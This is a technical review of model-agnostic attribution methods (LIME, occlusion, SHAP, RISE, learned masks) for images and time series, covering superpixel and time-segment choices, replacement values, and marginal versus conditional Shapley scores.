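# Occlusion, SHAP and mask-based attribution as alternatives to LIME for images and time series

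## How LIME explains a prediction, and the choices every alternative must make

An attribution method explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a score for how much it contributed. The parts may be patches of a photograph or stretches of a heart recording. The set of scores is called the attribution.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is among the best known of these methods. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which more than 21,000 papers had cited by January 2025, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025). LIME treats the model as a black box. It only needs to run the model on altered copies of the input and record the outputs, without access to the model's internals. Occlusion, SHAP, RISE and learned masks share this principle, but they differ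 in how they alter the input and how they turn the outputs into scores.

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, ran LIME on a photograph of a lion. The image classifier InceptionV3 outputs a likelihood that the picture contains a lion, and LIME highlights the five patches that most strongly support that class. LIME explains predictions on heart recordings (electrocardiograms, or ECGs) in much the same way. *Assessing the Impact of Downsampled ECGs and Alternative Loss Functions* shows the trace of a patient whom a network correctly classified as having atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. LIME produces one value per measurement, and darker red along the trace marks higher values.

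Ribeiro and colleagues tested what users can learn from such a picture by deliberately training a bad classifier. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They then showed 27 people ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Ten people trusted the model at first, but only three did after seeing LIME's explanations. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The result is easy to interpret because the experimenters knew the fault beforehand, which nobody does in ordinary use.

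An attribution also doesn't show how to change the prediction. *UniCoMTE* (2025), which proposes a competing method for explaining ECG classifiers, criticizes LIME for ranking the influential measurements without indicating how much changing them would affect the prediction. Its method looks for the smallest set of segments that flips the prediction when replaced. For recordings that the model had classified as abnormal, this set contained about three segments on average.

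### LIME on an image, step by step

The steps below follow the defaults of LIME's Python package. Garreau and Mardaoui analyse these defaults mathematically, and the package's documentation largely confirms them.

LIME first cuts the image into superpixels, groups of neighbouring pixels of similar colour. The default algorithm, quickshift, treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position, and groups the points around dense spots. The number of superpixels, d, is 72 in one of Garreau and Mardaoui's illustrations.

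LIME next creates a replacement for each superpixel, by default a flat patch in that superpixel's mean colour. The user can instead choose a single fixed colour, such as black.

LIME then makes 1,000 altered images. For each one, it independently keeps each of the d superpixels with probability 1/2 and otherwise replaces it with its flat patch. The mask z records these choices as a list of d ones (kept) and zeros (removed). LIME runs the model on every altered image, and the i-th run returns an output yᵢ, here the likelihood of "lion".

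Not all of these outputs count equally. An altered image gets the weight

π(z) = exp(−δ(z)² / 2ν²), with ν = 0.25,

where δ(z) is the cosine distance between the mask and a list of d ones, which stands for the original image. For a mask that keeps k superpixels this distance is 1 − √(k/d). The weight therefore depends on how many superpixels survive and not on which ones.

LIME is less local than its name suggests, because it mostly measures how the model behaves on images with about half their content removed. Each of the 72 superpixels is kept or removed with equal probability, so about 95% of the masks keep between 28 and 44 of them, and these masks get weights from roughly 0.32 to 0.68. An image with nine tenths of its superpixels intact would get a weight of about 0.98, but LIME almost never samples such an image.

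The last computation is a weighted ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large coefficients. LIME chooses the intercept β₀ and one coefficient βⱼ per superpixel so as to minimise

Σᵢ π(zᵢ) · (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼzᵢⱼ)² + λ‖β‖², with λ = 1.

The fitted linear model is the surrogate, and its coefficients are the attribution. A coefficient of 0.2 for the superpixel over the lion's eye means that, in the surrogate, keeping that superpixel adds 0.2 to the likelihood of "lion". The penalty changes little with 1,000 altered images and around 100 superpixels, and Garreau and Mardaoui drop it from their analysis. They prove that, without the penalty, the coefficients converge to a fixed limit as the number of altered images grows. By default, the package displays only the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients, so users must ask to see evidence against the class.

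LIME's procedure varies between implementations, however. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues greyed out the removed superpixels and measured closeness by Euclidean distance. They chose at random how many superpixels to keep, then which ones, which produces far more nearly intact images than tossing a coin for each superpixel. A selection step then left only K superpixels with non-zero coefficients. Xplique, another library, runs its version on 150 altered images with Euclidean distance and a width of 45. If a study reports LIME scores without the settings, readers can't tell which procedure produced them.

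The standard package handles time series less well. Its explainer for recurrent networks, a type of model for sequences, flattens a recording into a table row with one column for each time step of each channel. An ECG with 12 leads and 1,000 time steps becomes 12,000 columns. The explainer generates 5,000 altered copies by default, so the regression has more coefficients to estimate than data points. The ridge penalty still allows the regression to produce an answer, but the answer is hardly reliable. The obvious remedy is to group time steps into segments.

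### One function, and the choices around it

Each altered image keeps a set S of parts and replaces the rest, and v(S) is the model's output on that image. If D is the set of all parts, v(D) is the output on the original image and v(∅) is the output when every part is replaced. LIME's thousand outputs are a thousand values of v, and its surrogate is a linear approximation to v. With 72 parts there are 2⁷² sets, about 5 × 10²¹, so a method can try only a tiny fraction of them and must then summarize the results in a form a person can read.

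Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, showed that 26 existing methods fit this pattern. Three choices determine what they call a removal-based explanation:

1. how the method removes features from the model,
2. which behaviour of the model it explains,
3. how it summarises each feature's influence.

The methods in this comparison all make the second choice the same way, by explaining the model's prediction for one input, usually its output for one class. Some of the other 26 methods instead explain the model's error, on one example or over a whole dataset. The user still has to choose which output to explain, because the likelihood of "lion" and the likelihood of "tiger" define two different functions v, and so do a probability and its log-odds.

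The methods differ in how they remove parts and how they summarize the resulting outputs as scores. Occlusion removes one part at a time and scores it by the drop in output, v(D) − v(D∖{i}). RISE removes parts at random, as LIME does, but instead of fitting a surrogate, it scores part i by the average of v(S) over the masks that keep i. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Under this rule, the score of part i is the average change in v from adding i, over all orders of adding the parts one by one.

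Learned-mask methods search for a set of parts instead of scoring each part. Meaningful Perturbations looks for a small set whose removal lowers the output, by minimising v(D∖S) + λ|S|, where |S| is the number of parts removed and λ is the penalty for each. Extremal Perturbations fixes the size of the set in advance and looks for the set that gives the highest output when only its parts are kept. There are too many sets to try them all, so in practice the mask entries can take any value between 0 and 1, and an optimiser adjusts them gradually.

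| Method | Parts | Replacement | Masks | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (images) | superpixels | mean colour, or one fixed colour | random, each part kept with probability 1/2 | coefficients of a weighted linear surrogate |
| Occlusion | patches | zero | one part removed at a time | drop in output |
| RISE | cells of a coarse grid | zero | random, often with probability 1/2 | mean output when the part is kept |
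| SHAP (KernelSHAP version) | single features or superpixels | values from other data | sampled sets of many sizes | Shapley value |
| Learned masks | pixels or small regions | blur | found by optimisation | a small set that lowers the output when removed, or sustains it when kept |

Two of the table's columns, the choice of parts and the choice of masks, go beyond the framework. Covert and colleagues take the parts as given. They describe each method by the result it would give if every set of parts were tried, and treat the masks it actually uses as an approximation. Anyone explaining a photograph or an ECG has to make both choices before computing any scores.

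Because the choices are separate, they can be recombined, and the experiments in Covert, Lundberg and Lee's longer *Explaining by Removing* (2020) include more than 60 new combinations. The paper traces the whole approach to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares a case where some factor is present with one where it is absent and all else is equal. For images, keeping all else equal is the weak point. There is no picture of the same lion without its left ear, so the model receives one with a flat brown patch where the ear was, and v measures the response to the patch as well as to the missing ear.

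### Faithful is not the same as plausible

Faithfulness is how well an attribution describes what the model uses, whether or not the model is right. Plausibility is how well the attribution agrees with what a person expects to see. For the husky classifier, a map that highlights the snow is faithful even though it looks wrong. Highlighting the animal's muzzle instead would look plausible but hide the classifier's reliance on snow.

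Ribeiro and colleagues required explanations to have local fidelity, meaning that they match the model's behavior near the input. They tested this on logistic regressions and decision trees, which are simple enough to read directly, and which classified product reviews using at most ten words per review. LIME recovered more than 90% of the words these models used. This is good evidence for text, where LIME switched on and off the same features that the models used. Superpixels do not correspond to a deep network's features in this way, so the result does not automatically carry over to images.

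Cardiology offers the clearest evidence of how badly plausibility can mislead, because clinical guidelines specify which part of the heartbeat a diagnosis rests on. Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Inspection*, trained four ECG classifiers, one per heart condition, and compared the maps of 13 attribution methods with the guideline regions over many heartbeats. All 13 methods use the network's gradients, so the results do not cover LIME or related removal-based methods.

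For ischaemia, a shortage of blood supply to the heart muscle, the region to look at is the ST segment, a low stretch between two tall waves. One method placed 4.6% of its scores there, and a modified version placed 63.8% there for the same network. Random scores would have put 38.1% there. The two maps probably cannot both describe the network well. The guideline is not enough to determine which one does, because the network may have learned to detect ischaemia from another part of the beat. Gumpfer and colleagues state that they measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

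The method that scored 4.6% on ischaemia scored 97% on right bundle branch block, a conduction fault whose guideline region is the tallest spike of the heartbeat. The importance it assigned largely tracked the height of the signal, so a cardiologist who checked it only on bundle branch block would have thought it excellent.

### What drives people away from LIME

The first complaint is that LIME's explanation depends on where the superpixel borders fall. Garreau and Mardaoui applied LIME to a simple detector that fires when a certain shape is lit up. If the shape falls inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of about 1. If the borders divide the shape among three superpixels, each gets about 1/4, even though the detector and the picture are the same.

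The second is random variation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified the sampling of altered inputs as a source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) ran LIME 20 times on every example to steady the result. Fixing the random seed makes the explanation repeatable, but it may still be poor.

An altered photograph with half its area covered by flat patches is off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, so the model's output on it may be a poor guide to how the model behaves on real photographs.

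In their 2025 review of LIME variants, Knab and colleagues group the published complaints into five categories: locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability and efficiency. They list 48 techniques that modify one or more of LIME's steps, and label 23 as addressing fidelity and 20 as addressing stability, with some overlap. DSEG-LIME, for instance, takes its image parts from a large pretrained segmentation model, while LIMESegment and TS-MULE use segments designed for time series. SEGAL uses a generative model to produce altered time series that look more like real data.

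It is difficult to tell which of these repairs work. Knab and colleagues found no public code for half of the techniques, and many papers compared their variant only with standard LIME. An improvement over standard LIME does not show whether occlusion or SHAP would have done better on the same model, and the review deliberately does not address that question.

Some of LIME's problems would remain under another method. Its random variation comes from sampling, so occlusion, which doesn't sample, avoids it. But awkward parts and unrealistic replacements are built into v, so they affect any method that uses the same parts and the same replacement. Ribeiro and colleagues noted in 2016, for example, that if a model labels a photograph "retro" because the whole picture has a sepia tint, no pattern of present and absent superpixels can express the reason.

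## Choosing the parts: superpixels and time segments

Each additional part doubles the number of possible masks. If every time step in a recording of 1,000 steps is a separate part, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible masks, a number with 302 digits. Dividing the recording into 10 segments leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 masks, few enough to run the model on all of them.

Besides saving computation, grouping helps because removing a single pixel or time step rarely changes the output. Its neighbours carry nearly the same information. In a heart recording of 1,000 steps, every step can score close to zero when removed alone, even though together the steps determine the prediction. Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues (2020), who introduced the *timeXplain* framework for explaining time-series classifiers, argue that a model relying on isolated points would be badly overfitted anyway.

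Segments can also be too long. In a ten-second ECG with 100 measurements per second, a segment of 100 steps lasts one second, about one heartbeat at rest. Scores for such segments can show which beat mattered, but not whether the network used the tall spike or the ST segment after it. With very short segments, as with single time steps, the surrogate has too many coefficients for the sampling budget (the number of altered inputs per explanation) and starts to fit noise. In their experiments, Mujkanovic and colleagues used one segment for every five time steps, up to 30 segments, with 1,000 altered inputs per run. They chose these numbers by trial and left finding a general rule to later work.

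### Superpixels and square patches

Quickshift, LIME's default, gives the user no direct control over the number or size of the superpixels. SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering) does. The user asks for k superpixels, and SLIC places k centres on a regular grid, S = √(N/k) pixels apart, where N is the number of pixels. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels and k = 49, the spacing is 32 pixels. SLIC shifts each centre slightly so that it doesn't sit on an edge, then assigns every pixel to the nearest centre by the distance

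D = √(d_c² + (d_s/S)² · m²),

where d_c is the difference in colour, d_s is the distance within the image, and m sets how much position counts. Each centre then moves to the average of its pixels, and the assignment repeats until the centres settle. With a small m the superpixels follow colour edges. With a very large m colour hardly counts and they turn into near-squares, so a grid of square patches is roughly what SLIC produces when it ignores the picture.

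Compact watershed treats the image as a landscape with ridges where brightness changes sharply. It floods the landscape from a set of starting points, and each basin becomes a superpixel. A penalty on distance from the starting point keeps the basins similar in size. The Felzenszwalb algorithm instead groups adjacent pixels so that differences are small within groups and large between them. Its superpixels usually vary widely in size.

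Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, compared these four algorithms on photographs of blood cells. They trained a network to detect malaria and marked the sign of infection by hand in 100 images of infected cells, 85 of which the network classified correctly. For those 85, they used the Jaccard coefficient to measure how well LIME's top superpixel matched the marked area. The coefficient is the shared area divided by the combined area, so 1 is a perfect match.

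| Superpixel algorithm | Mean overlap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift, default settings | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| SLIC | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Compact watershed | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Tuning quickshift closed about four fifths of the gap to compact watershed, so most of the default's low score came from its settings. Schallner and colleagues tuned the algorithms to maximise this same overlap, and they expect compact watershed to do worse where the relevant features are large and uneven. An overlap of 0.98 with a hand-marked area is surprisingly high, and the calculation may have counted background pixels outside both selections. Agreement with a human marking measures plausibility, not faithfulness. The comparison did not include square patches.

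Badly placed boundaries distort occlusion's scores as well as LIME's. Suppose a classifier's output for "lion" falls from 0.9 to 0.3 when the lion's head is removed. If the head is one superpixel, occlusion gives it a score of 0.6. Now suppose a boundary splits the head in half. If either half is enough to keep the output at 0.9, removing one changes nothing, and both halves score zero. If both halves are necessary, removing either one lowers the output to 0.3, so each half scores 0.6, the same as the whole head.

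Merging the head with the background causes a different error. Suppose the head raises the output by 0.6 and the grass beside it lowers the output by 0.1. If the two effects add up, a superpixel that contains both gets a score of 0.5, and the map shows the grass as evidence for a lion.

In *LIMEcraft*, Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021) report that quickshift merges objects that partly cover one another, that zebra stripes disrupt it, and that noise changes the size of its superpixels. Their tool lets the user outline an object, then divides the inside and the outside separately so that no superpixel crosses the outline. This should help when the user knows which objects to keep apart, but it also builds the user's expectations into the explanation.

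Even a perfect outline shows only which part of the image the model used. In one test, a classifier gave a photograph of a skin lesion a 55% probability of being an ordinary mole. Changing the lesion's colour made the classifier give a 99.8% probability to a different benign condition. A score for the whole lesion could not have shown how much its colour mattered.

### Segments in time

Photographs have visible edges, but time series are hard to divide without domain knowledge, as Schlegel, Vo and colleagues (2021) note in *TS-MULE*, an extension of LIME to forecasting models. The simplest option is to use windows of equal length, but a border may then fall in the middle of a wave. Of the five alternatives in TS-MULE, one uses windows that grow exponentially longer towards the end of the series, and the other four derive the borders from the data.

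SAX segmentation sorts the measurements into levels and labels each level with a letter. Each run of the same letter is a segment, so the series aaabbaccc has four segments: aaa, bb, a and ccc. TS-MULE starts with three levels and adds more until it has about the number of segments the user requested. A steep wave crosses several levels quickly, so SAX can cut it into very short segments.

The remaining three use the matrix profile, which records the distance between each short window and its closest match elsewhere in the series. The "slopes" version cuts where this distance changes most abruptly, such as where a repeating pattern ends and something unusual begins. The two "bins" versions group stretches with similar distances and differ only in how they assign time steps that could belong to either of two groups.

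Schlegel and colleagues tested all six segmentations on three datasets and three networks. They replaced the highest-scoring time steps with zeros and compared the change in forecast error with the change after random replacement. Uniform windows worked well for inputs of 24 steps, while slopes did better for inputs of 72. For one network on the 72-step traffic data, most segmentations did worse than random replacement, possibly because that network already forecast poorly. Schlegel and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

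Change-point methods place borders where the statistical behaviour of the signal changes. Sivill and Flach (2022), in *LIMESegment*, adapted LIME to time-series classification, and their segmentation algorithm, NNSegment, belongs to this family. Lecture notes from the University of Würzburg set out its steps:

1. Slide a window of fixed length along the series and compute the correlation between every pair of windows.
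2. Link each window to the one it correlates with most strongly.
3. Join neighbouring windows when the link leads from one to the next.
4. Merge further by comparing the ratio of mean to standard deviation on either side, until the requested number of segments remains.

The procedure divides a single heartbeat into four segments. The last step is necessary because correlation depends only on a signal's shape, not its height. Without that step, the procedure would miss a stretch with the same shape but much less noise.

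### Parts that cover time and channels

Most recordings have several channels, so a part has to be defined by both its time span and its channels. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) explains a network that detects bank-account fraud from a customer's history. The input is a table with one column per event, such as a login or a transaction, and one row per feature, such as the amount or the location. TimeSHAP can treat a whole event, a feature across all events, or a single cell as a part.

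Parts limited to the current event can miss the events that contribute most to the score. In one sequence of 286 events, the transaction under examination contributed almost nothing to the fraud score. The largest contribution came from a change of account settings four events earlier, followed by a login and a series of transactions, a well-known pattern for stolen accounts.

Long histories are expensive, however. The median sequence in a sample of 1,000 had about 139 events and therefore 2¹³⁹ masks. Bento and colleagues used 32,000 masks per explanation, roughly one in 2 × 10³⁷. Their remedy is to merge old events into a single part:

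1. Split the sequence into the latest event and everything older.
2. Score these two parts with SHAP, which needs only four masks.
3. If the older part's score is smaller than a chosen tolerance, stop and keep it as one part.
4. Otherwise, move the most recent of the older events to the other side and repeat.

With a tolerance of 0.025, this pruning reduced the median number of parts to 14 and raised the share of sequences short enough to try every mask from 10% to 58%. Across ten repeated runs, the standard deviation of the scores fell from 1.71 times their mean to 0.98 times, which is still large. The test uses only the old events' combined score, so two old events with large but opposite effects would cancel out and be hidden in the merged part.

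Scoring single cells requires even more grouping. TimeSHAP first finds the important events and features, then gives separate scores only to the cells where an important event and an important feature cross. The other cells of each important event form one part, as do the other cells of each important feature. All remaining cells go into two more parts, one for the pruned events and one for the rest. For example, if two of 60 events and three of 10 features are important, 6 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 13 parts replace 600 cells.

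WindowSHAP uses time windows as parts. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025) describes a dynamic version that uses long windows for uninformative stretches and short ones around critical events. For a model that predicts government default, such windows could separate a year of gradual decline from a shock in the last week. *ShaTS* (2025), a method for detecting faults in industrial equipment, can instead group measurements by sensor. It then computes 44 scores, one per sensor or actuator, whether the input covers 2 time steps or 60, so the amount of computation stays nearly constant. However, these scores don't show when a sensor mattered.

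*GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) uses the data to divide both the channels and the time axis. It first groups channels that vary together, using a measure of statistical dependence that also captures non-linear relations. On a 12-lead ECG dataset, this produced eight groups, some of them pairs of adjacent chest leads. It then searches each group for change points. The method compares the distribution of values on the two sides of every candidate border and accepts the border if the difference exceeds what shuffled data would produce. It then searches each side in the same way. A part is one channel group during one of that group's time segments.

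To see which of the two steps helped, they switched each off on a dataset of electrical transformer readings. The scores below measure how much the forecast error grew as they removed cells in order of importance, so higher is better.

| | Change-point segments | Fixed windows |
|---|---|---|
| Related channels grouped | 25.86 | 23.25 |
| Each channel separate | 18.15 | 20.79 |

Change points did better than fixed windows when the channels were grouped, but worse when they were separate. Grouping also reduced the average number of parts from 41 to 24, so some of its benefit may come from having fewer scores to estimate. Change points raised the score by 2.6, but a minor setting had nearly as large an effect. In a separate test on the same data, raising the minimum segment length from 10 steps to 16 lowered the score by 2.4.

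### Do elaborate segments beat equal ones?

Researchers are still looking for better ways to segment time series. *ShapeX* (2025) learns short characteristic patterns, called shapelets, in a separate training phase, but the user still has to set their number and length. *TimeSeg* argues that earlier methods, including those with fixed-length patches, lack a principled definition of a meaningful segment.

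Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, tested whether the choice of algorithm makes much difference. They used five datasets:

| Dataset | Signal | Channels | Time steps | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GunPoint | hand position while drawing a gun or pointing | 1 | 150 | 2 |
| UWAVE | hand acceleration during gestures | 3 | 315 | 8 |
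| MilitaryPress | body positions during a strength exercise | 8 | 161 | 4 |
| EOG | electrical signals around the eye | 2 | 1,250 | 12 |
| KeplerLightCurves | brightness of stars | 1 | 4,767 | 7 |

On each dataset they trained four classifiers: ResNet, a convolutional network; a random forest; MiniRocket, which feeds the results of many convolutions into a linear model; and QUANT, which feeds quantiles of the signal into decision trees. They then computed SHAP scores using equal-length segments and seven other segmentation algorithms, including NNSegment. Binary segmentation, for instance, finds the best single cut and repeats the search on both halves, while bottom-up segmentation starts with many short pieces and merges them. They replaced removed segments with either zeros or the average of the training data, which they call backgrounds.

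The results were evaluated with two measures. InterpretTime replaces the time steps that have the highest positive scores with random or average values, and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls. AUC Difference replaces steps with those of an average example from an opposing class, then does the reverse, and compares the two curves. It ranks steps by the absolute size of their scores, so it also counts evidence against the predicted class.

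For most combinations of dataset and classifier, neither the segmentation algorithm nor the background made much difference. Equal-length segments usually matched or beat the alternatives and require no computation. One reason is that the other algorithms often produced segments of nearly equal length. Papadeas and colleagues conclude that the number of segments matters more than the algorithm. Their evidence that the algorithm matters little is stronger than their evidence that the number of segments matters, because the results they present compare algorithms, backgrounds and test settings but not different numbers of segments.

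The clearest exception was ResNet on the star data, where three algorithms (binary, information-gain and greedy Gaussian segmentation) produced very uneven segments. They did worse than the others when InterpretTime inserted random noise and removed segments were set to zero. They did better when it inserted the overall mean, especially with the average background. The algorithms' ranking therefore depended on how the test altered the data.

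The two measures also ranked backgrounds differently. For MiniRocket on GunPoint, the average background scored better than zero on AUC Difference but worse on InterpretTime. InterpretTime is probably less reliable here. Its original design includes adding noise during training, which Papadeas and colleagues left out because it made the classifiers other than neural networks less accurate. With the average background, the classifier's accuracy also rose again as the test corrupted more of the data, contrary to the measure's assumption. Papadeas and colleagues judge the average better in the few cases where the background mattered. In preliminary experiments, a set of random training examples did slightly better than either but took much more computation.

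### Dividing a segment's score by its length

SHAP gives each segment one score, but these tests rank individual time steps. Papadeas and colleagues divide a segment's score φ equally among its n steps, so each step gets φ/n and the steps' scores add up to φ. Copying φ to every step would make them add up to nφ, which exaggerates the importance of long segments.

This can reverse the ranking. Take a series of 100 steps in two segments:

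| | Length | Segment score | Score per step, copied | Score per step, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment A | 80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.005 |
| Segment B | 20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.010 |

With copied scores, a test that removes the top 20 steps takes them all from A. If A's effect is spread evenly over its length, the output falls by about 20 × 0.005 = 0.10. With divided scores, the test removes all of B, and the output falls by about 0.20.

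Dividing scores by segment length improved the test results in most cases. The gains were largest on the eye-movement and star data, where segment lengths varied most, and almost zero for equal-length segments, where division can't change the ranking. But division assumes that a segment's score is spread evenly across its time steps. If segment A's whole score came from one sharp spike, division would rank that spike below every step of segment B.

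### When frequency bands are better parts

Time segments, however they are chosen, don't help much if the model relies on something that runs through the whole recording, such as a steady vibration. Removing one segment leaves the vibration intact everywhere else, so every segment may get a small score. timeXplain can instead use frequency bands as parts. It applies the Fourier transform, which describes a series as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and divides the frequencies into bands that are narrow at the low end and wider at the high end. Removing a band takes those frequencies out of the entire recording. For models that rely on the overall level or variability of a series, timeXplain also has a version with two parts, the mean and the standard deviation.

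Time-segment scores can also be misleading for a model based on frequencies. Removing a spike also weakens certain frequencies. If the model uses those frequencies, its output changes and the spike gets a high score, even though the model does not detect spikes as such. Mujkanovic and colleagues computed time-segment scores for eight classifiers. One used only frequencies and another used time intervals, yet their scores had a median correlation of 0.56, among the highest of any pair. A user could not have told from these scores which classifier used frequencies.

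Rezaei and Liu (2024), in *Explanation Space*, show how to apply existing attribution methods to frequencies without retraining the model. If F is the Fourier transform, F⁻¹ its inverse and M the model, they define

M′(z) = M(F⁻¹(z)).

The new model M′ takes a list of frequencies z, converts it back into a time series and passes that to M. Because F⁻¹(F(x)) = x, its predictions are the same as M's, but the parts are now frequencies. Any other reversible transformation works too. For example, a short-time Fourier transform gives parts that each cover one frequency during one stretch of time, which suits audio.

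On FordA, a set of sensor recordings, a few frequencies dominated the explanation, while the explanation in time was much more complicated. Rezaei and Liu assume that a sparser explanation is easier to understand, but it isn't necessarily more faithful. Which explanation is sparser can also depend on the measure used. For one recording of an electrical device, the frequency explanation was simpler by a standard measure, but the time explanation was simpler by Rezaei and Liu's own measure.

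Frequency bands are a poor choice for brief events. A single sharp spike contains nearly all frequencies, so its importance spreads over many bands, and none of them shows when it happened. Mujkanovic and colleagues acknowledge that users may need to know what kind of information the model works with before choosing suitable parts. Users may not have that knowledge for a black-box model.

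## Choosing what replaces a removed part, and what that assumes about independence

Replacing a removed part with grey, a blur or a patch from another photograph produces a different function v in each case. Changing the replacement can move nearly half of the total score from one feature to another without any change to the model.

### Three assumptions that are easy to confuse

Critics often say that LIME "assumes independence", which can mean any of three things:

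1. Independent masks: the method decides whether to keep each part without regard to the other parts.
2. Marginal replacement: the method fills the removed parts without regard to the content of the kept ones.
3. Additive effects: the method treats a part's effect as the same whichever other parts are present.

LIME randomly keeps or replaces each superpixel independently of the others, so the assumption of independent masks holds by construction. This independence is useful because it isolates the effect of each superpixel. In a photo of a lion, for example, the altered images with the ear and those without it keep every other superpixel equally often, on average, so the difference in the model's output between the two groups is due to the ear.

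Marginal replacement ignores how the removed part depends on the parts that remain. In real photographs, a patch of mane makes a lion's face nearby very likely, and in an ECG each heartbeat resembles the next. A method that fills in the face without taking the mane into account produces unrealistic images.

Whether features have additive effects depends on the model, regardless of how the features are correlated in the data. Two features that are almost identical in every example still have additive effects in the model f = x₁ + x₂, while f = x₁ · x₂ has an interaction even if its features are unrelated.

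| Method | Independent masks | Marginal replacement | Additive effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (images) | yes | yes | yes, in its linear surrogate |
| Occlusion | no, it removes one part at a time | yes | no, but its scores add up to the total only if effects are additive |
| RISE | yes | yes | no, it averages over the other parts |
| KernelSHAP | no, it favours very small and very large sets | yes, by default | no, it divides interactions among the parts |

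### KernelSHAP also ignores the kept parts

Many users believe that SHAP handles dependent features better than LIME. The belief probably goes back to the 2017 paper in which Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP. They defined v(S) as the model's expected output given the values of the kept features, which is conditional replacement:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

This is hard to compute, because it requires knowing how the removed features are distributed for every possible set of kept ones. KernelSHAP, the practical version, instead takes K examples from the training data and computes

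v(S) ≈ (1/K) Σₖ f(x_S, xᵏ_rest),

where xᵏ_rest holds the removed features' values in the k-th example. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, identify this as the only step at which KernelSHAP assumes independent features. It is also the default in the SHAP package, as Covert and colleagues point out.

KernelSHAP preserves some of the dependence between features. It takes all the replacement values from the same training example, so they fit one another, though not necessarily the kept values. LIME's version for tables draws each replacement value separately, so it also loses the dependence among the removed features. TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for decision trees, has a mode that roughly approximates conditional replacement by following the tree's branches. Aas and colleagues warn that this approximation can be very inaccurate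 when features are dependent.

LIME has similar problems with dependent features, but the literature concentrates on SHAP. Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, suggest this is because SHAP's main selling point is its uniqueness. A proof that only one set of scores meets certain requirements is less impressive if the user must first choose among several functions v.

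### One model, two sets of scores

A model with two inputs can show the difference. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so the model ignores x₂. Both features are standard normal, with a correlation of 0.9. The input to explain is x = (1, 1), for which the output is 1.

| Kept features | v with marginal replacement | v with conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 0.9 |
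| both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only where the method keeps x₂ and removes x₁. Marginal replacement fills x₁ with values that average 0. Conditional replacement takes into account that x₂ = 1, so the expected value of x₁ is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

Two features can be added in only two orders, and the Shapley value averages over both. Under marginal replacement, adding x₁ raises the output by 1 in either order and adding x₂ changes nothing, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0.

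Under conditional replacement, x₁ adds 1 if it comes first but only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 if it comes second, so its score is (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55. Feature x₂ adds 0.9 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its score is 0.45. For any correlation ρ, the scores are 1 − ρ/2 and ρ/2, so as ρ approaches 1, the feature the model ignores gets nearly as much credit as the one it uses.

The choice of replacement changes occlusion scores even more. The only feature the model uses, x₁, gets a score of 1 with marginal replacement but 0.1 with conditional replacement, because removing it then lowers the output only from 1 to 0.9.

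### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the scores 1 and 0 are the right ones. They distinguish the features of an object in the world from the numbers fed into the model. In the world, x₁ and x₂ may have a common cause, but a user can type any pair of numbers into the model, and changing the second never changes the output. To measure an input's effect, they therefore recommend setting it to a value and letting the others vary as they normally do, which is marginal replacement. Observing that x₂ = 1, unlike setting it to 1, also changes what one expects x₁ to be.

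On this view, SHAP's definition is wrong and should use the replacement method that KernelSHAP adopted as a shortcut. Janzing and colleagues wrote their paper partly to discourage others from trying to improve SHAP with better conditional replacement.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) warn in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that conditional scores can give substantial credit to a feature the model does not use. If a fairness rule forbids using that feature, an auditor may wrongly conclude that the model broke the rule. In their test, a linear model predicted diabetes progression from data on 442 patients, using only three of the ten available features. The conditional scores for the other seven were not zero. Replacing removed features with the values of one fixed reference input gave all seven a score of zero.

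They also found that conditional scores can be fragile when computed directly from the training data. If no other patient shares any of a patient's exact feature values, any single feature identifies that patient. Whichever feature comes first then gets all the credit, so averaging over the orders gives all ten features the same score. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to cause this. Averaging over similar patients helps, but the scores then depend on how similar the patients must be.

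Defenders of conditional replacement want v(S) to be the best guess of the model's output for someone who knows only the features in S. Aas and colleagues note that the conditional expectation is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. Someone who knows that x₂ = 1 should expect an output of 0.9, but marginal replacement gives 0. Covert and colleagues argue that conditional replacement is the only approach consistent with the standard axioms of probability.

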